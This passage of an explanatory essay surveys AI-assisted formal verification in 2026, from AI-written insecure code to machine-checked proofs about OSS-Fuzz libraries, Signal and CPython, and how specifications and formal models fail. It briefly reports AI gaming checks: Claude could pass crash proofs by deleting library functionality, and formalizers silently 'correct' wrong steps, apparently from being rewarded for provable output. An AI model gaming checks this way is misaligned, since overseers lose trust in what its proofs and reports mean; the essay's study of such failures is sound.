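Code can work and still be insecure, but this doesn't mean that secure code is hard to prove secure. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, had seven models write 500 programs each for security-sensitive tasks such as handling memory and storing passwords. Their analysis tool flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. For 1,055 of them, the SMT solver Z3 found specific values that would trigger the flaw. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the tool. They tested mostly older or smaller models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the rates may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

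A typical flaw appears when a C program reserves 4n bytes of memory to hold n whole numbers of four bytes each. If the machine stores sizes in 32 bits, the largest size it can represent is 2³² − 1. When n is 2³⁰ + 1, the correct total of 2³² + 4 wraps around to 4. The program reserves four bytes and then tries to write more than a billion numbers into them, overwriting other data. Tests with small values of n would never reveal this.

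The fix is to check n before multiplying. This makes the program easier to prove safe, because the check establishes a fact used in the proof. Without the check, no valid proof exists for a machine with 32-bit sizes. On a 64-bit machine, the same multiplication usually wouldn't wrap around. As with Bentley's binary search, whether the unchecked code is safe depends on which machine the analysis assumes.

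The models could often recognise these flaws. When Blain and Noiseux asked them to review their own faulty programs for security, the models found the problem in 70 of 89 cases. Asking them to write secure code in the first place helped much less, lowering the share of flawed programs from 64.8% to 60.8% in a trial with 50 tasks and five models. The models evidently had some of the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it while writing, which is a problem with how they write code, not with proof.

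A proof would catch some of these flaws and miss others. Verus would reject the unsafe multiplication automatically, because it requires a proof that arithmetic can't overflow. But some of the programs protected passwords with SHA-256, a function so fast that an attacker who steals the stored results can test huge numbers of guesses. A programmer could prove that such a program accepts the right password and rejects wrong ones, but the passwords would still be vulnerable to this attack unless the specification also required a suitably slow function.

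Blain and Noiseux didn't test whether the programs did their jobs, so their study can't show how often working code is insecure. Researchers could measure that by running functional and security tests on the same programs. If 60% of the programs worked and half of those also resisted attack, the functional tests would have missed security flaws in 30% of all the programs. To learn about provability, researchers would also have to try to prove the secure programs correct.

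## How large a system can be formally verified?

Most of the programs that the strongest agent wrote in Vero were short. Real systems are much larger, and the work of proving them correct has usually grown faster than their size. In October and November 2026, however, AI agents produced millions of lines of proofs about widely used software, including the Signal messaging app. It is harder to measure how much software these proofs cover, because a theorem may apply to only some uses of a program and rule out only some kinds of failure.

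### What experts verified by hand

For years, the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler marked the limits of verification. A kernel is the core of an operating system, and seL4 is a small one, with about 8,700 lines of C in 2009. Its developers proved that the C code does what a detailed specification requires. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) reports that the kernel took roughly two person-years to build and twenty to verify. ImperialViolet cites the developers' retrospective for the same ten-to-one ratio. It also notes that the project lasted long enough for them to become very experienced, so lack of practice doesn't explain the effort.

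CompCert compiles C programs into optimised machine code. Its theorem is, roughly, that the machine code behaves only as the C program allows. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* credits the project with showing that people could prove a realistic optimising compiler correct. CompCert took far less work than seL4, probably in part because a compiler divides naturally into stages. Each stage translates the program from one form into the next and has its own proof that the program's behaviour stays the same. If every stage preserves the behaviour, so does the whole chain, and nobody has to reason about all the stages at once.

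### Why proof grew faster than code

The parts of a kernel are harder to separate because they share data. Suppose that every page of memory must either be free or belong to exactly one program. Any function that starts a program, stops one or moves memory could break this rule, so the developers have to prove that each function preserves it. With 100 functions and 10 such rules, there are up to 1,000 facts to prove. A system ten times larger might have 1,000 functions and 100 rules, which gives up to 100,000 facts. Many of these are trivial because most functions never touch most of the data, but the effort could still grow with the square of a program's length, as in the rough model of effort based on seL4.

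Concurrency also makes verification harder, because a proof has to cover every order in which the steps of different threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) could happen. Suppose a counter holds 5 and two threads each add 1 to it. If both read 5 before either writes its result, both write 6, and one addition is lost. Two threads of 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and two threads of 20 steps each in about 138 billion. Programmers usually prevent such conflicts with locks, which let only one thread use a piece of data at a time. The proof then needs a rule specifying which lock protects which data, and every function that uses the data has to follow it.

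Repairing proofs after each change to the code, as agents did in Spiwack's small project, also took effort. ImperialViolet describes how the seL4 developers practised "proof engineering", organising their proofs to reduce this work.

Models can now do much of this repair in larger projects too. In a June 2026 presentation, Lean FRO described how the researcher Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker enforces rules about which parts of a program may read or change a piece of data. Sergey's Lean proof has 39,000 lines. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 repaired broken proofs, carried changes through the rest of the development and filled in routine cases. New proof strategies still needed a person, and reasoning about function calls took two days. The project took 27 working days. Without AI it was estimated to take five or six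 months, four or five times as long, although nobody did the work by hand to test the estimate.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, avoided much of the usual work by choosing a specification that already existed. In October 2026 they published proofs about libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Lim and colleagues describe the process as follows:

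1. The developers of each library have already written a fuzz test, a short program that passes generated input to some of the library's functions.
2. A compiler combines the library and its fuzz test into a single program for a RISC-V processor. For C and C++ code, it adds checks that make the program crash if, for example, it reads outside an array. Without these checks, such an error might go unnoticed.
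3. Theorem's software combines the compiled program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, then generates a statement that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of this statement by hand.
4. Claude writes a proof of the statement in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
5. If Claude finds a real bug, it changes the library. The software generates a new statement for the changed program, and Claude proves that instead.

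Claude can easily cheat at the last step by removing functionality, because a library that does nothing is unlikely to crash. The developers therefore penalised changes to the code, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affected, and logged and audited every change.

The project covered 239 fuzz tests, or entry points, in 123 libraries. By each theorem, the program finishes normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, with no memory error or failed check, however the modelled operating system responds. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them. The 64 MB limit can be raised, but this requires generating and proving a new statement.

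Claude also found hundreds of bugs, some of which had gone undetected for years, according to Anthropic. A few appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long, and fuzzers rarely reach such bugs. The libraries had already gone through OSS-Fuzz, so these results are evidence that the proofs catch bugs that fuzzing misses.

Smith puts the total at 180 million lines of Rocq, or about 750,000 per entry point. This is consistent with the roughly 600,000 that Lim and colleagues give for a typical proof.

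The length of a proof is a poor guide to how much code it covers. One of the libraries, cJSON, reads and writes JSON, a common text format for data. Its proof has about 630,000 lines for 391 lines of C, or roughly 1,600 lines of proof per line of C, compared with 23 for seL4. But only a tenth of the proof concerns cJSON itself, which is about 160 lines per line of C. The proof also has to cover any other library code copied into the compiled program. A proof about machine code also takes much smaller steps than a proof about C, since one line of C may become several instructions.

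Unlike the seL4 developers, Claude had little reason to keep its proofs short. A large ratio of proof to code mostly reflects how much computation the proof took, which affects the cost but not the guarantee.

### How much of a library a fuzz test reaches

Programmers write fuzz tests to find crashes quickly, and a typical test calls a few functions in a fixed order. The theorem is restricted in the same way. Lim and colleagues at the National University of Singapore illustrate this with a small library of three functions, which open a stream of data, read from it, and close it. The reading function has a bug. It limits each copy to the total length of the stream instead of the number of bytes still unread.

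The fuzz test opens a stream, reads up to 64 bytes and closes it. At the start of a stream, the number of unread bytes equals the total length, so the faulty limit happens to be right. A proof can establish that the program does not crash on any input.

Another program might open a 64-byte stream and read 40 bytes twice. After the first read, 24 bytes remain. The second read should copy only those 24, but the function checks the request against the total length of 64, so it copies all 40 and reads 16 bytes past the end of the data. The proof about the fuzz test is correct, but this ordinary use of the library still causes a memory error.

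To estimate how common such gaps might be, Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries with publicly released proofs. On average, a library's fuzz test included 22.1% of its public functions. The researchers then had AI agents write broader tests, called verification harnesses, which included 89.3% on average. The table shows six of the libraries. Its line counts exclude tests and examples.

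| Library | Purpose | Lines of code | Functions in the fuzz test | Functions in the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cJSON | Reads and writes JSON | 4,002 | 6.5% | 100.0% |
| bzip2 | Compresses data | 5,871 | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| zlib | Compresses data | 17,445 | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| Zstandard | Compresses data | 50,891 | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| Varnish | Speeds up websites | 120,139 | 0.7% | 71.7% |
| Leptonica | Processes images | 144,883 | 10.2% | 97.5% |

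These percentages don't measure how much code the proofs cover. One public function may do most of a library's work by calling many internal ones, while others may be short and simple. The count also ignores the order of calls, so even a test that includes every function could miss the bug in the streaming example. For cJSON, the two measures roughly agree, since the 391 lines in the proof are just under a tenth of the library's 4,002.

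A verification harness treats its input as a list of instructions. In the streaming example, each pair of bytes encodes an instruction to open, read or close a stream, and the harness skips any instruction that would break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream. Every permitted sequence of calls corresponds to some input, so a proof that the harness never crashes on any input would cover every program that uses the library properly.

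That proof is much harder to write. Claude could follow the single sequence of calls in a fuzz test from start to finish, but a harness allows sequences of any length, so the proof needs an invariant that holds after every call, such as "the reading position never goes past the end of the stream". For a real library, the invariant also has to describe complicated structures in memory, and Claude would have to prove that it holds for machine code. No agent found this kind of invariant for the blockchain program in Vero.

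Lim and colleagues published their harnesses as a challenge but have not proved them. They also found new bugs when they used the harnesses for ordinary fuzzing. The October project therefore shows that agents can prove limited facts about hundreds of real programs, but provides much less evidence that agents can verify whole libraries of the same size.

### Signal, down to the machine code

Google DeepMind tried to prove a deeper property of a single system. In June 2026, Lean FRO was still describing the verification of Signal as a public "moonshot". On November 10, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reported proofs about libsignal, the library that encrypts Signal messages. The researchers used the library's unmodified code, compiled for AArch64, the type of processor in most phones.

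The proofs cover two parts of Signal. A handshake called PQXDH lets two people agree on a first secret in a way that should resist quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys as they exchange messages. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that the handshake's secret stays secret, along with three other properties:

- **Authentication:** an attacker can't impersonate one of the two people.
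- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once the two people have exchanged new keys.

Code that sent every message unencrypted might never crash, but it would fail all of these properties. Cryptographers have often proved such properties about a protocol's design, but a programming mistake can still undermine a sound design. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect a protocol's guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used program.

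The verification used two standard kinds of cryptographic proof. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption can't be broken without the key. A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and considers any attacker with limited computing power, so it has to account for a small chance that the attacker succeeds. Computational proofs are more realistic but usually harder.

One AI agent, guided by people, wrote the specifications in Lean. A team of other agents then searched for proofs without human help. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel confirmed that it matched the approved specification, so the agents couldn't succeed by proving a weaker statement.

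Published figures for the size of the proof differ. The summary of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), gives "over three million lines", while the paper gives about 6.5 million. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), a German news report from the same day, cites DeepMind for a figure of over six million. The paper's figure is the best one to use because it comes from the full technical account and the news report supports it. The lower figure may come from an earlier draft or count only some of the proofs.

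The number of lines people have to trust matters more. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. That is about one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but the trusted lines are still three times the length of the seL4 kernel.

According to Schock, the work took four weeks, and DeepMind says such tasks used to take teams of experts years. As a check, the developers took an isolated copy of the code and put back two bugs that Signal had already fixed. Both times the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. This is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to prove it secure, because a proof attempt can also fail when the agents aren't good enough. But the developers chose both bugs knowing what they were, and two cases are too few to estimate how often the specifications would miss a new one.

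EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the theorems cover a small program that uses libsignal for conversations between two people, not all of Signal. They don't apply to group chats. The proofs also leave out key generation, so none of the guarantees would help if the phone produced keys that an attacker could guess.

### New programs and copies of old ones

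Some projects have agents write new code designed for proof, which avoids the difficulty of reasoning about existing machine code. F\*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* describes a garbage collector for OCaml. A garbage collector frees memory that a program no longer needs. An error can destroy data that the program still uses, and the damage may not show up until much later. To rule out such errors, a proof has to cover every object in memory and every pointer between them.

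Agents wrote all of the garbage collector's code and proofs, which come to more than 100,000 lines of F\* and Pulse, a related language for programs that modify memory. The resulting C code can replace the garbage collector in OCaml 4.14.0, and the developers tested it with that version's compiler and runtime system. Agents also wrote a verified implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web connections, with more than 100,000 lines of code and proof. It can exchange data with the unverified OpenSSL library.

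These are substantial pieces of software, and both work with existing programs. But the F\* developers warn that agents can produce far more than people can review. They advise people to choose the main abstractions themselves, so that agents have a good structure to work within and people can understand what the agents prove.

*The Prover Is the Judge* reports a project of similar size. An agent wrote 77,700 lines of SPARK code, including cryptographic algorithms, TLS 1.3 and a client for the Matrix messaging system. The verifier proved 49,280 conditions. Tobias Philipp, who supervised the agent, estimates that this took 20 to 40 times less human effort than verification by hand. The proofs still missed several critical defects.

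A compiler is again a favourable case. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* presents Solidus, a compiler for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. Its developers proved that the compiled program gives the same outputs as the original on all inputs, apart from details such as running costs and memory layout. The theorem models only one program at a time, although the compiler also handles programs that call others.

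Rewriting every existing program would take a long time, so other projects use agents to analyse software already in use. Lean Squad, which Syme (2026) describes for GitHub, studies a codebase, writes specifications and proves them in Lean with almost no human work. Across three real projects, it proved more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs show that it can find something useful without guidance, but the number of theorems is harder to interpret. The agents chose what to prove, and 1,200 easy theorems could leave the most important behaviour unexamined.

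CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, shows how much work a large existing system may require. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 copy its functions into Lean line by line. One of them calculates the length of a range of numbers. For a range that starts at 0, stops before 10 and goes up in steps of 3, it computes

1 + (10 − 1 − 0) / 3 = 4

The range contains 0, 3, 6 and 9, so the answer is right. Extreme ranges are harder because the distance between the smallest and largest 64-bit integers is almost 2⁶⁴, too large for an ordinary signed integer. The C code uses unsigned integers, which go back to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, and the Lean copy has to do the same. Otherwise the proofs might not apply to CPython, just as Bentley's proof didn't apply to real machines.

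By November 2026 the project had 613,318 lines of Lean with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. A second agent had reviewed and accepted 4,071 functions, which made up 16% of CPython, including 35% of the built-in types but only 10% of the interpreter's core. At the same rate, all of CPython would take about 3.8 million lines of Lean. The core may well be harder than the parts the agents finished first.

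The work also led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. But the proofs are about the Lean copy. Andrews and Zhang compared each copied function with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, so the connection between the proofs and the C code depends on testing. Amazon's Cedar also relies on testing to connect its proofs to its code.

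### Theorem's cost forecast

Theorem has estimated the cost of extending its approach to most open-source software. It projects that $134 million could pay for verifying 95% of the machine code in the Nix collection, a very large set of software packages, by the end of 2027.

The forecast assumes that verification speed doubles every two months, a 64-fold increase each year. About 14 months separate the October project from the end of 2027, enough for seven doublings, or a 128-fold increase.

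A simple calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose the cost of a proof falls at the same rate as speed rises, and all the work takes place at the prices of late 2027. If speed doubles every d months, the cost becomes

$134 million × 2^(7 − 14/d)

| Time for speed to double | Increase over 14 months | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (Theorem's assumption) | 128 times | $134 million |
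| 3 months | 25 times | $680 million |
| 4 months | 11 times | $1.5 billion |
| 6 months | 5 times | $3.4 billion |
| No improvement | None | $17 billion |

Doubling every four months would still be very fast, but the cost would be 11 times higher. These figures exaggerate the effect somewhat if Theorem expects to do part of the work earlier, at higher prices. Even so, the $134 million estimate depends mainly on the predicted pace of improvement. The trend could also slow once developers have made the easiest savings.

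Reusing proofs could make the forecast more realistic. In the cJSON example, nine tenths of the proof, or 567,000 lines, was not about cJSON itself. If those lines could serve for all 239 entry points, and each entry point needed another 63,000 lines of its own, the total would be about 16 million lines, compared with 151 million if Claude started again each time. Lim and colleagues list reusing proofs across shared code as future work.

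Larger programs could instead raise the cost per line. If effort grows with the square of a program's length, a price per line based on small programs will be too low for large ones. The fuzz tests partly avoid this problem because each follows a limited path through its library, but the problem would return for proofs about every permitted use.

Verifying 95% of the machine code could still leave out the programs that are hardest to verify, some of which may be among the most important. The forecast also covers how much code is verified, not what is proved about it, and proving that a program doesn't crash takes much less work than proving that it does its job. Theorem sells verification and so has an interest in optimistic forecasts, but this one has a number and a date, so anyone can check it at the end of 2027.

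### Threads, shared libraries and processors

Most everyday software has features that the October project's models don't include. The models describe single-threaded programs, whereas web browsers and databases run many threads at once. A proof that a program with one thread won't crash doesn't extend to a program with two, because the second thread might free memory just before the first reads it.

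Researchers have verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system with this kind of concurrency. The proof covers several processor cores that share memory and respond to interruptions from devices. One theorem, which includes the kernel and the command-line programs that run on it, proves that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world", provided there is no crash or other error. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the mathematical model of the processor. Large multithreaded applications have far more shared data than xv6, so this result doesn't settle how much work it would take to verify them.

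Dynamic linking presents a different problem. The October project put all of a program's code into one file, so the proof could cover every instruction. Many programs instead load shared libraries when they start, and an update to a library changes what the program does without changing the program's file. A proof would have to include explicit assumptions about each library, and someone would have to prove that every new version satisfies them.

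Another limit of the October proofs is that they apply to RISC-V, while most laptops and servers use x86 or Arm processors. A different compiler, or different settings for the same one, can produce machine code with different faults, so a proof for one processor doesn't automatically cover the others. DeepMind's work on Signal shows that agents can work with Arm code. For x86, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Leip believes is the first published proof to cover a complete Linux program from start to finish. He notes that x86 instructions are considerably harder to model than RISC-V ones. The program is still a single file with no shared libraries, so the result removes only one of the restrictions.

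Full functional correctness probably takes the most work to add. cJSON could read the number 12 as 21 every time without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, which break a program's unstated rules, rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. A proof that those failures never happen can miss the same bugs. Some of the fuzz tests check more. A test for a compression library may compress the data, decompress it and crash if the result differs from the original, so proving that the test never crashes also shows that no data is lost. This check is easy to write because the right answer is the input, but for most other functions someone has to specify the right answer.

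## What a checked proof does not establish

When a checker accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions that its author supplied. Tolmach and Klaus note that no checker can establish whether the formal model matches the real program or whether the specification matches what people want. A proof also depends on software that may have bugs, such as the checker and the code that runs the finished program. Studies from 2026 give some idea of how often each of these problems occurs.

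### Models that don't match the code

People often prove properties of a large system using a simplified formal model of it. If the model leaves out an error that the real program can run into, the program can have a bug even though the proof about the model is correct.

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI can write such models of real systems in TLA+, a language for describing how a system moves from one state to the next. *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?*, an article from the operating systems research association SIGOPS, gives results for newer AI models on eleven systems.

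The developers of the benchmark had once asked Claude to model Etcd, a data store that runs on several computers and keeps their copies consistent with a protocol called Raft. Claude's answer compiled and ran, but it was essentially the model of Raft from the appendix of the original research paper. It contained very little about how Etcd carries out the protocol. The benchmark therefore goes beyond compiling and running the answer:

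| Check | Results for leading AI models |
|---|---|
| Syntax: does the formal model compile? | Near 100% for most |
| Runtime: can the standard TLA+ tool run it? | 30% to 92% |
| Conformance: do its steps match those of the real system? | About 46% on average |
| Invariants: does it have the required properties? | About 41% on average |

For the conformance check, the developers record the real system running and split the recording into steps, each made up of an action and the states before and after it. The TLA+ tool then checks whether the formal model allows each step.

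Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper, a service that helps computers coordinate, failed this check in two ways, one of which involved leader election. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by exchanging votes, and each server remembers only the latest vote from every other server. Sonnet's version kept the old votes too. Suppose there are three servers and a candidate needs two votes to win. Server 1 votes for A, while server 2 votes for A and then switches to B. A and B should now have one vote each, but Sonnet's version still counts server 2's old vote, so A wins with two.

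Sonnet's version also ignored any message from a round of voting newer than the server's own. A real server moves up to the newer round and then processes the message, which happens in every election. A proof about Sonnet's version would not cover this behaviour or any bugs in it.

These scores are for AI models working without an agent's tools. The same team's agent, Specula, now gets full marks for conformance and invariants on all the tasks. But full marks cover only the recorded steps. In one run, the recording of a lock never included one of the lock's operations, so that operation was not checked.

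Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a proof assistant mechanically where possible. Correcting a mistake in a translation rule fixes the translation of every program that uses the rule, whereas people have to find a language model's mistakes one at a time. They also suggest differential fuzzing, the method Amazon used to compare Cedar's Lean model with its Rust program. Fuzzing can't prove that the two always agree, but it catches some differences with little effort.

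Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues combined these methods in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (October 2026). They mechanically translated VeriContest's Rust programs into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 then proved every theorem about all 1,007 problems. To check the translation, they ran Lean versions of the programs on 19,555 test cases and got the same output as the Rust versions every time. But the tests covered only 105 of the programs, so people have to trust the translator for the rest.

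### Specifications that don't match the intent

A specification can be wrong in four ways. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a problem much like LeetCode 34, which asks for the first position of a target in a sorted array, or −1 if the target is absent. The table shows the result of trying to prove a correct binary search against each faulty specification.

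| Mistake | Example | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition allows too much | The array need not be sorted | The proof fails, because binary search needs a sorted array |
| Precondition allows too little | No number may appear twice | The proof succeeds but doesn't cover arrays such as [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] |
| Postcondition requires too much | The answer can never be −1 | The proof fails, because the target may be absent |
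| Postcondition requires too little | Any position of the target will do | The proof succeeds, and so would a proof of a program that returns the wrong position |

Specifications that cover too few inputs or require too little of the output are the most dangerous, because these flaws don't make a proof fail and so are easy to miss.

Agarwal and colleagues asked AI agents to write Verus specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces. They tested each specification on Codeforces' official tests and on "hacks", inputs that competitors devised to break one another's programs. A specification counted as correct only if it gave the right verdict on every test. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%.

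Nearly half of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures would have gone unnoticed in tests that used only valid inputs and correct answers. On 19% of all the problems, its specification accepted every valid case but also an invalid input or a wrong answer. The model could usually program the tasks it failed to specify correctly. It attempted Python solutions to 187 problems for which it wrote faulty specifications, and 153 of the solutions were correct.

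A model that sees the code may write a specification that describes what the code does instead of what it should do. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) calls a specification "misled" if it copies a program's bug and "weak" if it fails to exclude the bug. A verifier accepts the faulty program in both cases. The paper's system, RULER, has the model work out the expected preconditions and postconditions from the written requirement before it sees any code.

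Formal statements in mathematics go wrong in similar ways. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the extreme value theorem, which guarantees that a continuous function reaches a maximum on a suitable set. One version is faithful, and another is false because it omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point.

The last one swaps the order of two phrases, so "there is a point whose value is at least as large as every other" becomes "for every point, there is a point whose value is at least as large". In the same way, "someone here is at least as tall as everyone else" would become "for each person here, someone is at least as tall", which is always true because that someone can be the same person. Lean accepts all three versions as well-formed statements, and the last one takes only a line or two to prove.

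### Do better formalizers hide more mistakes?

A formalizer, a model that translates ordinary language into formal statements, should preserve false claims as well as true ones. Someone who uses Lean to check a chain of reasoning wants to find the wrong steps, and can't if the formalizer quietly corrects them.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a formalizer fixes errors in the reasoning it translates. A language model altered 12,784 correct steps of mathematical reasoning to make each one wrong. A formalizer translated both versions, and a separate model tried to prove or disprove the results. If an altered step became a provable theorem, the formalizer had "silently corrected" it. The true rate may be higher, because the proving model sometimes fails to find a proof.

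In one example, the correct step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The altered step gave 51 instead of 45. A formalizer called Kimina translated the altered step into a Lean theorem with three parts:

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(x : ℕ)` | Let x be a natural number: 0, 1, 2 and so on |
| `(h : 3^x = 5)` | Assume that 3ˣ = 5 |
| `3^(x+2) = 51` | Then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 |

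The theorem assumes that 3ˣ = 5 for a natural number x. This can never be true, because the powers of 3 for natural numbers are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. An impossible assumption implies anything, including that 3ˣ⁺² is 51, so Lean would accept a proof of the theorem. When Kimina translated the correct step, it made x a real number. The assumption then holds for x ≈ 1.465, and 3ˣ⁺² is 45. If Kimina had also made x a real number in the altered step, the theorem would have been false.

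All four specialised formalizers in the study silently corrected many of the altered steps. Goedel, which was the best at translating correct steps, was also the most likely to correct wrong ones on the three hardest of the four problem sets. Cornish and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training models to produce provable Lean. If so, it is another result of rewarding a model whenever its output passes a check.

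Such a tradeoff within a single skill doesn't seem to apply to formalizers in general. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus all corrected fewer mistakes than the specialised formalizers did. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also had fewer detected failures overall than Goedel on every set. These models are much larger than the specialised ones, which have seven or eight billion parameters, so size may explain some of the difference.

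A compiler's error messages can also lead a model to change the meaning of what it is translating. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean wouldn't accept a statement containing the slip, so the system kept revising it until it had removed the student's mistake.

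Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Beyond Compilation* by having GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10. This rule agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases on a random sample of another system's translations.

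| GPT-5.2 | Compiled | Judged faithful | Share of compiled statements judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Lean's feedback | 54 | 45 | 17% |
| With Lean's feedback | 203 | 127 | 37% |

Feedback nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, but it increased the number of unfaithful ones by an even larger factor, so compiling became a weaker sign that a translation was faithful. With two further tools, 87.2% of the statements compiled and 57.7% passed as faithful. Human reviewers read all 67 statements that compiled but failed the faithfulness check, and confirmed that 54 had real errors.

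Some of these errors are hard to spot without knowing Lean well. One textbook statement was that a non-empty set of matrices must contain the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Some matrices have no inverse, but Lean's mathematical library gives them the inverse 0 for convenience. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity.

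The newest models in the study did far better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra produced Lean that compiled for 94.3% of the statements, and Claude Opus 5.5 for 96.0%. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, rejected 54 of these translations, but two other AI systems reviewed those 54 more closely and found real errors in only four. However, nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, Opus 5.5 helped review its own work, and the models may have seen the textbooks during training. Still, the results suggest that the tradeoff in small formalizers comes from their design and training, and that stronger models can largely avoid it.

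### Testing a specification with wrong answers

One way to find a weak specification is to check whether it rejects wrong answers. Xie and colleagues did this for VeriContest after experts had reviewed the specifications. To produce the wrong answers, a language model wrote subtly flawed versions of each solution, another tool made small changes to the code, and a program altered some correct answers directly. The median problem had 2,610 wrong answers.

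A postcondition is a logical statement, so it doesn't normally run as a program. Xie and colleagues built a tool that could turn 85% of their postconditions into runnable code, and they reviewed the rest by hand. They found 60 incomplete postconditions this way, including the one for LeetCode 34 that accepted [−9, −8]. These made up about 6% of the benchmark, even though experts had been looking for this kind of mistake.

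Passing tests doesn't show that a specification is right. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) examined 7,081 programs that had passed verification against specifications written by mostly older language models. Tests flagged 23.6% of the specifications. Of those that passed every available test, only 63.2% were proved equivalent to a reference specification. Some of the rest may also be equivalent, since failing to find a proof doesn't show a difference.

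To find out what tests miss, Wang and colleagues made 943 changes to specifications they had proved equivalent to the reference. The tests detected 81.8% of the changes. One undetected change removed the requirement that a number N be positive, which allowed N to be 0, but kept the requirement that an array have exactly N elements. Every invalid input in the tests had an array of the wrong length, so the altered specification still rejected them all.

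The tests also missed all 72 changes that made a postcondition stricter. The correct answers in the tests came from one program, and the verified program behaved the same way, so its answers also met the stricter requirement. Suppose a problem accepts any shortest route, but the specification requires the one that comes first alphabetically. A program that always picks that route would pass every test, even though the specification wrongly rules out other correct programs. This kind of mistake is fairly harmless if nobody plans to replace the program.

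Comparing a specification with a reference covers every input, but the reference may be wrong. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious references from 762 and found possible defects in 36. When they corrected one of these, 10 of the 11 specifications that had disagreed with it were equivalent to the corrected version.

Asking a language model to judge the specification takes little effort but is less reliable. GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of 191 faulty specifications that it had written itself. As specifications improve, a smaller share of a judge's rejections are correct. Suppose a judge makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, on good and bad specifications alike. If 30% of specifications are bad, 79% of its rejections are correct. If 1% are bad, 8% of its rejections are correct, and people will spend most of their time investigating false alarms. Zhang and colleagues think this helps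 explain why so few of GPT-5.2's objections to the newest models' specifications were right.

### The bug underneath lean-zip

Even a correct proof of the right specification depends on other software. The compression program lean-zip is a good example, because people have studied both its proofs and its failures. Its main theorem is that for any data smaller than 2³⁰ bytes (about a gigabyte), and at any compression level,

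decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a presentation from May, sums this up as "round-trip correctness, every compression level, machine-checked". The theorem guarantees that nobody will lose data by compressing it and decompressing it again with lean-zip. By itself, it doesn't guarantee that the compressed data is any smaller. A program that simply copied its input in both directions would satisfy it too. Nor does it cover files that other programs made, which is one reason lean-zip has separate proofs about the compression format.

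*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 fuzzing trial. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, because Claude might give up too soon if it knew the code was verified. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, along with tools for detecting memory errors.

The crash and the memory error both involve the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, and no theorems cover that part. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed data, and the archive reader requests that many bytes without checking the number against the actual size of the file. A 156-byte file can therefore list a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), which makes lean-zip run out of memory and crash.

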